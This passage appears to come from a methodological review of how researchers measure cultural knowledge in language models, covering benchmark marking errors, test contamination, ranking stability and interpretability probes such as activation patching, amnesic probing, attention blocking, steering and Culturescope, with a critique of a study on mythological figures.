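The amount of training text is a less convincing explanation for the results on specificity. English has the most training text of any language, yet only 40.0% of the English statements about England were specific to England. A better explanation may be the one suggested for *GeoMLAMA*, that people rarely write down what everyone around them knows. English texts about Egypt or Japan are often written for foreigners and emphasize what is unusual, so asking in English may bring out an outsider's view of a country.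 For Egypt, the use of Standard Arabic could also matter, because many countries share it.

Models may do better in the local language when the task is to match local people's answers rather than name distinctive things. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* found that models' answers to value surveys were typically closer to a country's results when asked in that country's language, with some exceptions. No single language is best for every test, so researchers should ask in both languages and report the results separately.

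### Errors in marking

When a model writes its own answers, exact matching often rejects right ones, as it did with Persian answers in the SemEval competition. This distorts comparisons between languages unless it happens equally often in each, in which case it lowers all the scores by the same proportion. For example, if a model knows 60% of the answers in both English and Persian, but exact matching accepts 90% of its right answers in English and 70% in Persian, it will score 54% in English and 42% in Persian.

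This problem also affects tests that strictly limit the reply. Chiu and colleagues limited each reply to two tokens and accepted only the correct label. Some models occasionally began with words such as "This question" instead of a label, and these replies counted as wrong.

A model can mark free answers more flexibly, but it may also accept wrong ones. If t is the true share of right answers, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

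score = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly scores 78%, and one that answers 20% correctly scores 27%. The judge's mistakes lower the first score by 2 points and raise the second by 7, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 51. The same would happen to the gap between a country that a model usually answers questions about correctly and one that it usually gets wrong.

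To correct for such errors, researchers need people to mark a sample of the answers. Kabir and colleagues checked 200 free answers and agreed with GPT-4o's classification on 95.7% of them. That agreement is high, but it is an average, and the judge only had to identify an opinion. Judging facts about a country is harder if the judge doesn't know the country either. It would be more useful to estimate s and f separately for each language, since a judge that works well in English may miss local names or dialect words elsewhere.

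### Questions the model has seen before

A model's score may also be too high because the test was in its training data. A model that has memorized a question and its answer may be unable to answer a similar question about the same custom. Learning about the custom itself from a website is legitimate, because models learn nearly everything they know about culture from text.

Chiu and colleagues point out that some cultural benchmarks take their material from Wikipedia and other websites that developers also use to train models. They avoided this by having people write new questions on a platform whose provider did not permit training on the data. But once a benchmark is public, later models can learn from it, as may have happened with BLEnD.

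Changing the order of the options can reveal whether a model has memorized the letter of the correct answer, but not whether it has memorized the wording. A stronger check is to compare the model's score on the published questions with its score on new questions of the same type and difficulty that the researchers have kept private.

Didenko and colleagues wrote new scenarios for GYROval partly because, they note, researchers have found evidence of well-known psychological questionnaires in training data. But new wording has not been tested on people as established questions have. In a study the paper cites, returning to a survey's original wording made the least stable question more reliable.

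### Scores change, but does the ranking?

A defender of question-answering tests could reply that a score can be useful without being exact. If a change of format raises or lowers every model's score by a similar amount, the test can still show which model did best.

Didenko and colleagues designed GYROval to test this idea for values. Its 224 scenarios cover seven topics and give the model four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf and judging someone else's behaviour. Twenty models answered in English, and eleven of them also answered in Russian and at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random.

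To compare the models' rankings, the researchers used Kendall's W. Without ties, it is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of conditions and n is the number of models. S measures how much the models' rank totals differ, by adding up the squared distance of each total from the average. Suppose two topics rank three models 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3. The totals are 3, 3 and 6, so S is 6 and W is 0.75. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give 1/m on average.

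| What changed | Conditions | Models | W, emancipation | W, secular values | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Topic | 7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Language | 2 | 11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Temperature | 2 | 11 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

All the rankings agreed more than expected by chance, but the scores changed considerably. On average, the models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% when judging someone else. Across topics, the rate ranged from 55% for science to 76% for family. A score of 70% is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the scenarios behind it.

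The order of the models was most stable at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both scales, but some models in the middle moved much more. On the emancipation scale, T-lite, a Russian model, ranked 19th in one role and fourth in another. Because each role has its own scenarios, even perfectly stable models would not keep the same order. Didenko and colleagues estimate that the average rank correlation between roles on the secular scale could have reached about 0.56, but it was only 0.35.

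These results also come from a single format. Every scenario asked for a choice between two options, and the researchers didn't vary the wording of the instructions. In other work they cite, changing the instructions considerably changed how models ranked on many tasks. Another study compared the values each model favoured on a questionnaire with those it expressed when writing freely about situations. The typical rank correlation was 0.04, so the order of a model's values on one test barely predicted their order on the other.

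GYROval also measures the values a model expresses, not its knowledge of a country, so tests of cultural facts may not be as stable. On *CulturalBench*, GPT-4o scored highest in both formats, but Claude 3 Haiku scored lowest in one and Llama 3 8B in the other.

A stable ranking also doesn't show that a test measures what it should. GYROval usually put the secular or emancipative option second and never changed the order, so a model that tended to choose the second option would rank high in every role, on every topic and in both languages, whatever values it expressed. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but the pilot's records don't include the number of scenarios or the models tested. They plan to repeat part of the test with the options in both orders.

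## How can one test whether a model uses the cultural information it encodes?

Jackson and colleagues found signs of nationality in a model's hidden states but did not establish whether those signs influenced its writing. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change its hidden states and see whether the output changes.

### Swapping one hidden state for another

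The most common method is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state from one run of the model with one from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, gives an example with three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris", and the researcher saves its hidden states. In the second, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum sentence but replaces the hidden state of one token at one layer with the one saved from the first run. If the prediction shifts towards "Paris", that hidden state carried enough information to change the answer. The researcher then tries other tokens and layers.

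The choice of sentences determines what an activation patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre shows where the model processes the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for an Italian one shows where it processes the language. To find where a model represents the country in a question about Japanese breakfasts, a researcher would patch from the same question about Mexico, not from a question about Japanese weddings.

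The direction of the swap also matters. Copying a state from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original state was necessary. Suppose two parts of a model can each supply the fact that Ukko is Finnish. Disrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, and a researcher who tried only this would wrongly conclude that neither part matters. If the model needs both parts, restoring only one won't bring back the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup components that become active only when others fail. In one study they cite, these made up for about 70% of the loss.

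A changed output shows that the altered numbers can affect the answer to those particular sentences, but not that the model normally produces its answer this way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a geometric example. Suppose a model's hidden states for some category have two numbers and always lie within a distance of 1 from their average, (0, 0). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the average and so would never occur naturally.

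Researchers have found that three common methods of intervention push hidden states outside their natural range. This can be harmless if the shift doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate parts of the network that normally play no role, which may happen to produce the expected output.

### Removing a property

Another approach is to delete a property from the hidden states and see what the model can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for grammar. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, and removed the directions that it relied on. They then trained another classifier on what was left and repeated the process until no classifier could beat the most common label. For a single direction w of length 1, the removal step is

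h′ = h − (w · h)w

where w · h is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching numbers. In the earlier example of a country classifier, the gelato statement had the hidden state (3, 1) and the maple syrup statement (1, 2). Removing the direction that separates Italy from Canada turns them into (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5). Both now lie exactly on the dividing line, so the classifier can't assign either to a country.

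Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from BERT's final hidden states and checked how often it still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time, because the word was visible in the text. The table shows four of the properties, and its last column gives the result of removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Classifier's accuracy | Most common label | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
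|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The classifier could easily detect where a phrase started, yet removing this information did no harm. Across all six properties, the classifier's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much harm removal did. BERT may still use phrase boundaries at earlier layers, because removing them from some middle layers lowered BERT's accuracy when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted.

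Removing random directions is an essential control, because deleting anything from a hidden state can do damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties, and for two of them the random removal did more damage than the targeted one. For detailed parts of speech, the original method required 765 removals from hidden states of only 768 numbers. They then removed just one direction per label, which runs from the average hidden state of the other labels to the average hidden state of that label. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% when they removed the same number of random directions. This difference is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

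For 22 countries, this method would remove only 22 directions from a hidden state of several thousand numbers. But the result would be hard to interpret, because a direction that separates statements about Japan from the rest probably also carries information about rice and chopsticks. If the model then did worse on questions about Japan, the cause might be losing information about the country itself or about food.

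### Blocking the link between a people and a custom

Researchers can also block information from moving between tokens. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and these weights add up to 1. To block information from one of those tokens, the researcher sets its weight to zero, and the remaining weights grow in proportion so that they still add up to 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

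Floro and Benedetto (2026) used this method in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* to study whether models apply what they know about which people a custom belongs to. They took 66 cultural items from N4, a benchmark about cultural appropriation. In one question, a festival needs a speaker on Feng Shui and has two equally experienced candidates, a Chinese person and a Caucasian American. The model can choose one of them or answer that either would do. N4 counts choosing the Chinese person as correct. Many people would disagree, but Floro and Benedetto take no position because they only need a decision that the association between Feng Shui and Chinese people could influence.

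They wrote 847 pairs of questions. In a pair about the Hindu festival of Holi, for example, one question includes an Indian candidate and the other replaces that person with someone from another unrelated group. For each question, they calculated

S = log(P(c) / (P(a) + P(b)))

where a and b are the two candidates and c is the answer that either would do. The average difference in S within a pair is the strength of the cultural association in the decision. Suppose that a model gives c a probability of 0.6 when one candidate is Indian and 0.9 when neither is. The values of S are 0.41 and 2.20, so the strength is 1.79. A constant preference for the third option would raise both values equally and cancel out.

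They then reworded each question to test knowledge directly, asking which of the two identities is most associated with Holi, with "neither" as the third option. They measured the strength of the association in the same way. The table shows the results for the four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The last two columns show how much the strength of the association changed when they blocked the link from the related identity to the item in two or three attention heads.

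| Model | Strength in decisions | Strength in knowledge questions | Change in decisions | Change in knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.45 | 12.31 | −23.5% | −26.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.95 | 8.69 | −13.2% | −4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 4.90 | −16.4% | −31.1% |
| Nemo-12B | 0.91 | 4.57 | −12.3% | −12.3% |

The association was about four to five times as strong in the knowledge questions as in the decisions. Gemma picked the related identity in 89% of the knowledge questions but only 26% of the decisions. So a researcher who tested only decisions would greatly underestimate how many of these associations the model encodes.

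Blocking the links weakened the association in every model, by 9% to 17% in the versions without instruction tuning. Two controls suggest that this wasn't just general disruption. In the instruction-tuned models, blocking the link from the unrelated person made the association 5% to 6% stronger. Floro and Benedetto also blocked links in 400 random sets of other heads from the same layers, and none had as large an effect. The models therefore seem to use these links when they decide.

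Floro and Benedetto also argue that the models have the knowledge but struggle to apply it. The gap between the two kinds of question supports this for these 66 items. But the blocking experiment doesn't isolate a mechanism for applying knowledge, because in seven of the eight models (all but Gemma's instruction-tuned version), blocking weakened the association in the knowledge questions at least as much as in the other kind. Floro and Benedetto accept that the same heads are involved in both retrieving and applying the association.

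A model may also know that Feng Shui is Chinese but answer "either" because it treats candidates equally, as companies often train chatbots to avoid discrimination. That answer wouldn't be a failure to apply knowledge. Floro and Benedetto reply that the gap was similar in the versions without instruction tuning. But the strength in decisions was only 0.04 to 0.19 in those versions, so the related identity changed the odds of answering "either" by a factor of at most about 1.21, compared with about 30 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B.

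They chose the heads for their ability to distinguish pairs of questions, then tested them on the same pairs. The comparison with random heads makes it unlikely that this explains the whole effect, but a test on new pairs would be stronger evidence. Other parts of the model may also have compensated for the blocked links, in which case the percentages understate how much the heads matter.

Strengthening the links had a small effect in the opposite direction. When Floro and Benedetto doubled the links' contribution, the four instruction-tuned models gave N4's preferred answer 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points more often. On questions about neutral topics such as cryptocurrency, where N4 expects equal treatment, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.0 points, and by 1.9 to 5.0 points at five times the normal contribution. The models had therefore begun to distinguish between people without justification.

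### Amplifying cultural features

Steering changes a model's output by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its hidden states as it generates text. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja and colleagues built such vectors for the 22 countries in their classifier study. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent each hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers can often interpret a feature from the texts that activate it. In Gemma-2-9B, a feature for olives and olive oil was active in statements about Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Several of Russia's most distinctive features concerned sanctions and international politics rather than customs.

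Khanuja and colleagues kept the features that carried the most information about the country and averaged their activity over each country's statements. They explain the next step with an invented example that has three statements per country. The last row, calculated from their formula, is Japan's average minus the average for the other two countries.

| | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
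| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Steering towards Japan | 4.67 | −2.17 | −0.83 |

The autoencoder converts the last row back into a list v with as many numbers as a hidden state. The new hidden state is then

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. In this example, steering towards Japan makes tea less likely, even though one of the Japanese statements mentions it, because tea is more prominent in the British ones. The method therefore emphasizes what sets a country apart, which isn't always what is typical of it.

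The researchers first looked at which countries Gemma-2-9B favours by default. They gave it creative writing prompts, such as a request for a story about a boy and his kite, and compared the features of each response with the country averages. With no country in the prompt, 33.1% of the responses were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. Every response has to be closest to some country, even an explanation of photosynthesis or a day in the life of an astronaut on Mars, so these figures don't mean that 60% of the texts were recognizably American or British.

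They then compared steering with an ordinary prompt that included a sentence such as "I am from Thailand". Two language models judged which text better reflected the country's culture, and a disagreement counted as a tie. When the steered model's prompt didn't name the country, its text won 48% of the comparisons and lost 24%. On rarity, or how little known the cultural references were, it won 53% and lost 17%. When the prompt did include the sentence naming the country, the steered text won 55% of the comparisons on culture.

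The results varied a lot by country. For Thailand, steering alone beat the prompt that named the country in 19 of 25 comparisons and lost in three. For Egypt, it won five and lost 11, but steering combined with naming the country won 13 and lost five. Khanuja and colleagues don't know why steering needs the extra cue for Egypt.

They conclude that models often have knowledge of less familiar customs that ordinary prompts do not bring out. But a steering vector also adds information to the model. In the invented example, it adds the link between rice and Japan, which comes from the labelled statements. A real vector may also add associations from GPT-4.1, which wrote about half of the statements.

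Researchers use the same steering vector for every prompt about a country, so the vector can't supply a particular recipe. If a steered model gives the correct ingredients and steps for a little-known Thai dish, most of those details must come from the model's own training. Researchers could test this by building the vector only from statements about etiquette and festivals, then asking for recipes. They could also put the words for the strongest features into an ordinary prompt. If that worked as well as steering, the success would depend on the hints rather than on access to the model's hidden states.

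The prompting baseline was also rather weak. A user who writes "I am from Thailand" and asks what happened to the Titanic hasn't asked about Thai culture, and may just want to know about the Titanic. A fairer comparison would use a request for a story that features lesser-known Thai customs. The researchers also chose the steering strength separately for each country, as the lowest value that beat the ordinary prompt on cultural score while keeping the text fluent. This favours steering unless they chose the strength on different prompts from those used in the comparison.

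Using language models as judges is another weakness, particularly when they rate rarity. A model with little information about the country might accept a made-up festival as real and rate it as very rare.

Even perfect grading wouldn't show that the model normally relies on the direction used for steering. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes between something researchers can use to control a concept and a variable the model itself uses. A direction may combine several concepts, or steering along it may work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

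A model may encode knowledge even when steering fails. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), flexible classifiers could recover five groups of factual concepts from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at that layer had no effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works best when the examples used to build the vector all differ from their counterparts in a similar direction. If the statements about Egypt vary more than those about Thailand, the average for Egypt may poorly represent both the country and what the model knows about it.

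### Having a model describe its own hidden states

Yu and colleagues also used patching, but their method, Culturescope, has a model describe a hidden state in words. The model first answers a question, such as where people from Greece most like to go on holiday within the country. In their example, it answers "Zakynthos", a Greek island. At each layer, the researchers add up the hidden states of the nouns and verbs in the answer. They then insert the sum into a second prompt, which contains lists of related words and ends in a placeholder, "x". The model continues with its own list, which in the example includes Mykonos, Santorini and Istanbul. A filter then keeps the words closest in meaning to the question.

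They use these lists to measure what they call cultural flattening, when a model confuses one culture's distinctive traits with another's. For each word k and culture y, they compare the number of times it appears, g, with the number expected if all cultures used it at the same rate:

E = (words listed for y × appearances of k) / words listed for all cultures

χ = max(0, g − E)² / E

A word's χ is high if the word is distinctive of the culture and zero if it appears no more often than expected. The flattening score from culture t to culture s is the sum of the χ values for t of all words that also have a χ above zero for s.

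Suppose the model lists 100 words each for China, South Korea and Mexico, including the three words below. Each of these three words appears 30 times in total, so E is 10 for every country.

| Word | Count for China | Count for South Korea | Count for Mexico | χ for China | χ for South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahjong | 18 | 12 | 0 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Kimchi | 2 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 32.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

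Only mahjong has a χ above zero for both China and South Korea. The score from China to South Korea is therefore 6.4, and the score in the other direction is 0.4. Something distinctively Chinese has spread into the lists for South Korea, but hardly anything distinctively Korean has spread into those for China. Chess doesn't count toward either score because it is equally common everywhere.

In Llama 3.1, Yu and colleagues found strong connections from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia had weak connections overall, and Yu and colleagues again attribute this to the model's limited knowledge. Weak connections may therefore mean either that the model keeps a culture distinct from others or that it has limited knowledge of that culture.

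The score is also sensitive to small changes. If mahjong had appeared nine times for South Korea instead of 12, E would have been 9 and South Korea's χ would have been zero, so the score from China to South Korea would have fallen from 6.4 to zero. The score does not distinguish confusion from real overlap between cultures. For example, Iran and Azerbaijan share some customs, which a well-informed model should list for both countries.

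In one of their two tests of Culturescope, Yu and colleagues replaced the real hidden state with random numbers. The words it listed were then much less similar to the question (for Llama 3.1, 0.149 compared with 0.325 with the real state). This shows that the hidden state influences the list, but a hidden state from an answer about Greek holidays would be expected to do better than random numbers. Inserting the state from an answer about another country would be a harder test. Some of the words may also come from the second prompt, whose examples include South Korea, Turkey and Samsung.

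Adding the listed words to the original questions as hints raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 48.5% to 54.6% on everyday questions from BLEnD, but lowered it from 71.3% to 65.2% on a task of finding names in social media posts. The hints can therefore help, but that doesn't show that the model relied on the same words when it answered without them.

A model may also invent a description of a hidden state. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined Patchscopes, the method on which Culturescope is based. Llama 3.1 correctly named the country a food comes from 21% of the time with Patchscopes and 58% of the time when it just read the text and the question. A model can therefore give good descriptions on such a task without special insight into the hidden state.

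They then invented people with made-up countries and favourite foods, and taught these facts only to the model that writes the descriptions, not to the model that supplied the hidden states. With Patchscopes, the describing model still named the right food 38% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were at most ten foods and the method allows several attempts. But the rest must have come from the describing model's own training, prompted by the person's name.

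In Culturescope, the same model answers the question and describes its hidden states, so any real facts in the description are at least encoded in the model. But it may retrieve them only while writing the description. Given a hidden state for "Zakynthos", a model that encodes facts about Greece could list Mykonos and Santorini even if it had used neither to produce its answer. To test this, researchers would have to remove the information about those islands from the hidden states while the model answers the question and see whether the answer is still "Zakynthos".

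## When a model answers wrongly, is the knowledge missing or only unspoken?

A wrong answer may mean that a model never learned a fact, or that it learned the fact but the question didn't bring it out. In the first case, the model needs more training data or a way to look things up, while in the second it may only need a better question. To tell the two apart, researchers can run several kinds of probe on the same items and compare the results.

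Chelombitko and colleagues did this for mythology, in the study behind the earlier example of Ukko. They took 27 roles from a standard catalogue of folk motifs, such as the sun god, the household spirit and death as a person. For each role, they named one figure from each of ten cultures: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian. Four of the 270 entries are empty because the culture has no such figure (for example, Finnish mythology has no flood hero). They tested 18 open models with 1 to 35 billion parameters.

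### Three tests of the same names

The first test is the classifier probe described earlier. The model reads a sentence such as "Ukko embodies the role of the supreme sky god," and a linear classifier picks one of the ten cultures from the average hidden state of the name's tokens. The second test is multiple choice. The question gives the culture and the role, and the options are the ten cultures' figures for that role. The third test is a similar question without options, so the model has to write the name itself. An answer counts as right if at least three of five wordings produce the expected name.

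Averaged over the models, the classifier was right 79% of the time, multiple-choice answers 67% and free answers 26%. Guessing would score about 10% in the first two tests and close to zero in the third.

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the differences between cultures but fail to turn them into the right words. On this view, training on more text from neglected cultures would address only the smaller part of the problem. They recommend measures that improve the output, such as having models look up facts or training them on cultural questions.

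They support this by sorting the items for each model into four groups, according to whether the classifier and the free answer were right.

| | Free answer right | Free answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | "Preserved": 5% to 24%, depending on the model | "Decoding-suppressed": 65% on average |
| Classifier wrong | "Surface luck": at most 6% | "Representationally flat": 18% on average |

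The decoding-suppressed group, the items that the classifier gets right but the free answer gets wrong, was the largest in every model. But its size adds little information beyond the two average scores, because a high score on one test and a low score on the other will always produce a large group like this, even if the results are unrelated. If the classifier is right on 79% of items, the free answer is wrong on 74%, and the two results are unrelated, then 0.79 × 0.74, or 58%, of items will fall into the group.

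The shares also don't quite match the paper's other results, probably because the researchers sorted the items using scores from before they re-marked the answers. The shares leave only 17% of items with a right free answer, while the paper reports 26% elsewhere. With the newer scores, the decoding-suppressed group would still average at least 53% and remain the largest.

### Knowing that Ukko is Finnish, and knowing what he does

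The conclusion depends on whether the three tests require the same knowledge, and they don't. The name comes first in the classifier's sentence, and a decoder reads only the text to the left, so its hidden states for "Ukko" are the same whether the sentence then describes him as a sky god or a water spirit. The classifier therefore has no access to the role and can only learn which culture the name belongs to.

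Multiple choice doesn't require knowledge of the role either. All ten options fill the same role and each comes from a different culture, so a model can answer correctly if it knows which name is Finnish. Only the free answer requires knowing that Ukko is linked to the sky. A model that knows Ukko is a figure in Finnish mythology, but not his role, could pass the first two tests and fail the third. The sorting would then label the item decoding-suppressed, although the model doesn't know Ukko's role.

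Two further tests would help separate these cases. Researchers could offer only Finnish options, such as Ukko, Ilmarinen (the smith) and Tuoni (lord of the underworld), so the model has to know their roles. They could also ask in plain text which mythology Ukko comes from. That question matches the classifier's task, so a model that failed it while the classifier succeeded would be a much better example of knowledge that is represented but not expressed.

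Even a model that knows both facts may do worse in one direction than the other. The classifier and the multiple-choice test supply the name, so they test recognition, whereas the free-answer question tests recall. A model that fails only at recall has relevant knowledge, but it did not necessarily retrieve the right name internally and then fail to write it.

### Questions without a single right name

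Part of the drop from 67% to 26% probably comes from the questions, because some of the roles are too vague to have one correct name. For the magic weapon of Norse mythology, the answer key lists Gram, the hero Sigurd's sword, so a model that answered with Thor's hammer would be marked wrong. For the Norse sun god it lists Baldr, while Sól, whose name means "sun", is the answer for a separate role, the origin of the sun. For the Chinese goddess of love it lists Yue Lao, the Old Man under the Moon.

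Vague roles lower the scores for free answers but hardly affect the other two tests. In the multiple-choice test, Gram is the only Norse option, so nobody has to choose between it and the hammer. Models almost never produced the expected names for three roles: repeated transformation, the taboo against looking at something, and a man who turns into a bird. Chelombitko and colleagues observe that success largely depended on how strongly popular reference works link a role to a single figure. The study doesn't compare the models with people who know each mythology well, which could show how high a score is possible.

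The paper also describes some roles inconsistently. In one place, catalogue number A420 is the god of the sea and T110 is the world tree, but in the full list A420 is the god of war and T110 is the goddess of love. If the questions had used one description and the answer key the other, correct replies would have been marked wrong. But these two roles are among those that models answered best, so the mistake is probably in the description rather than the test.

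### The classifier is not a ceiling

The table shows why the classifier's score is not a good measure of what a model knows, and so can't show how much the model knows but doesn't express in its answers. The last two columns give the difference, in percentage points, between free answers and each of the other tests.

| Model | Classifier | Multiple choice | Free answer | Classifier minus free answer | Multiple choice minus free answer |
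|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 20% | 9% | 70 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 74% | 25% | 63 | 49 |
| Phi-4-mini | 83% | 52% | 20% | 63 | 32 |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% | 55 | 55 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 61% | 41% | 27% | 34 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69% | 95% | 43% | 26 | 52 |
| Average of all 18 | 79% | 67% | 26% | 53 | 41 |

The classifier measured more knowledge in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, than in Gemma-4-31B, which gave the most correct answers. In five models, including Gemma-4-31B, multiple choice scored higher than the classifier, so these models must contain information about which name belongs to which culture that the classifier didn't detect.

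One reason is that the classifiers were trained on only about 216 entries at a time. Chelombitko and colleagues write that accuracy levels off as the classifiers get more entries, but for Gemma-4-31B it rose from 46% with a quarter of the training entries to 57%, 62% and finally 69% as more were added. It would probably have kept rising with a larger training set.

The classifier can also score well without much help from the model. A simple program that saw only the letters of the names scored 60%, presumably by picking up patterns such as the Finnish ending "-nen". The hidden states added an average of 19 points to that score, and for the smallest Gemma model the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

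Some of the test names weren't new to the classifier either. Väinämöinen and Kalma each fill three of the Finnish roles, and Lemminkäinen and Tonttu two each, so 10 of the 27 Finnish entries share a name with another. Entries with the same name have identical hidden states, because the role comes after the name. If one copy is in the training set and another in the test set, the classifier can get the test copy right just by memorizing the training copy. The program that used spelling had the same advantage, so the 19-point gain is more informative than the 79%.

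The choice of measure reverses one of the study's findings. Chelombitko and colleagues report that the gap between the classifier and the free answer shrinks as models get larger. But the gap between multiple choice and the free answer grows from the smallest to the largest model in all five families they compare. (Llama-3.2-1B rarely replied with an option letter, so its gap of 11 points may be too small.) Larger models may improve faster at recognizing names than at recalling them. The vague questions could also produce this pattern, since they would limit the free-answer score of a model that recognizes nearly every name.

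### Do the wrong answers turn into Zeus?

Chelombitko and colleagues describe the failure as a collapse onto dominant traditions, where a model asked for a Finnish or Egyptian god names the Greek or Roman equivalent. If this were the usual mistake, a model's wrong answers to different wordings of a question should often match. But when the answers to all five wordings were wrong, they shared the same first word only 1.1% of the time. According to the paper's own introduction, wrong answers tend to be refusals, vague replies or other figures from the right mythology.

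The 1.1% figure overstates the disagreement, because many replies don't begin with a name. Across all replies in the study, accuracy falls from 19% to 7% if the first word has to be the right name. Still, a model that regularly answered "Zeus" would have shown more than 1.1% agreement.

The evidence of a collapse is better for Rome. In the multiple-choice test, 49% of the wrong answers to Roman questions were the Greek figure for the same role, compared with about 11% if the errors had been random. However, the answer key gives the same name for both cultures in five roles, including Apollo as sun god and Prometheus as the thief of fire. Unless the researchers merged the identical options, a model could pick the right name and still be marked wrong. A typical model got about 11 of the 27 Roman questions wrong, and chose the Greek figure in about five of those. Choosing at random between the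 identical options would account for two or three of these Greek answers.

The ranking of the cultures doesn't fit a simple preference for Greece and Rome either. Greek names did best in free answers, followed by Roman names. But in multiple choice, Japanese names came first with 78%, and Roman (59%) and Finnish (58%) names came last.

### Where in the network does the name appear?

Chelombitko and colleagues used the logit lens to find out when a model arrives at a name. This method takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's state into token probabilities. The result roughly indicates what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

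In every model, the lens showed the first token of the expected name as the top prediction for 5% of the items only in the last 12% of the layers. Most models never reached 25%. The classifier usually peaked much earlier, for example at layer 8 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers infer that the models encode the culture first and fail later, when they convert it into words.

This comparison uses different inputs for the two methods. The classifier reads hidden states from a sentence that contains the name, while the lens reads hidden states from a question whose answer is the name. A model can recognize "Ukko" in an early layer when the name is in the text, but the name may still be absent from its hidden states when the question mentions only "the supreme sky god" of Finnish mythology. If the lens finds no trace of Ukko, the model may not have retrieved the name, or the lens may have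 missed it because it applies the model's final step to earlier layers, which that step isn't designed for. A classifier trained to detect particular names in the hidden states for the question would be a more direct test.

The study's activation patching experiment has a similar problem. The researchers replaced the last token's hidden state in a question about one culture with the corresponding state from a question about another, then checked whether the model gave the second culture's name a higher score than the first's. The effect typically peaked about 89% of the way through the network, where this happened in 75% of cases.

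In six models, the effect of replacing a hidden state peaked right at the end of the network. One would expect a late peak for almost any question, because the prediction of the next word depends on the last token's hidden state at the final layer, and replacing that state replaces the whole prediction. The late peak therefore doesn't show that a name was present earlier and then suppressed.

The experiment was also small, with five roles and four pairs of cultures, or 20 cases per model. For Gemma-4-31B, the best model in free answers, the swap produced the expected preference in at most eight of the 20 cases. One of the 18 results, for Qwen-3.6-27B, is an estimate from the logit lens because the patching failed.

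### Asking in two languages

The study's strongest sign of unspoken knowledge comes from comparing a model's answers in two languages. Chelombitko and colleagues asked every question in five English wordings and five in a language linked to the culture, such as Finnish for Finnish gods, Italian for Roman ones and Modern Standard Arabic for Egyptian ones. A model that gives the right name in only one of the two languages must have some access to the fact, unless it made a lucky guess.

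English did slightly better overall, at 23% compared with 19%. It led by 24 points for Greek mythology and 18 for Egyptian, which people outside those countries mostly study through English-language scholarship. The native language led by 7 points for Chinese mythology and 6 for Finnish. This is weak evidence that a native language helps, because the leads are hardly larger than the 4-point difference for Mesopotamia. Both Mesopotamian versions were in English, since nobody speaks Sumerian or Akkadian any more.

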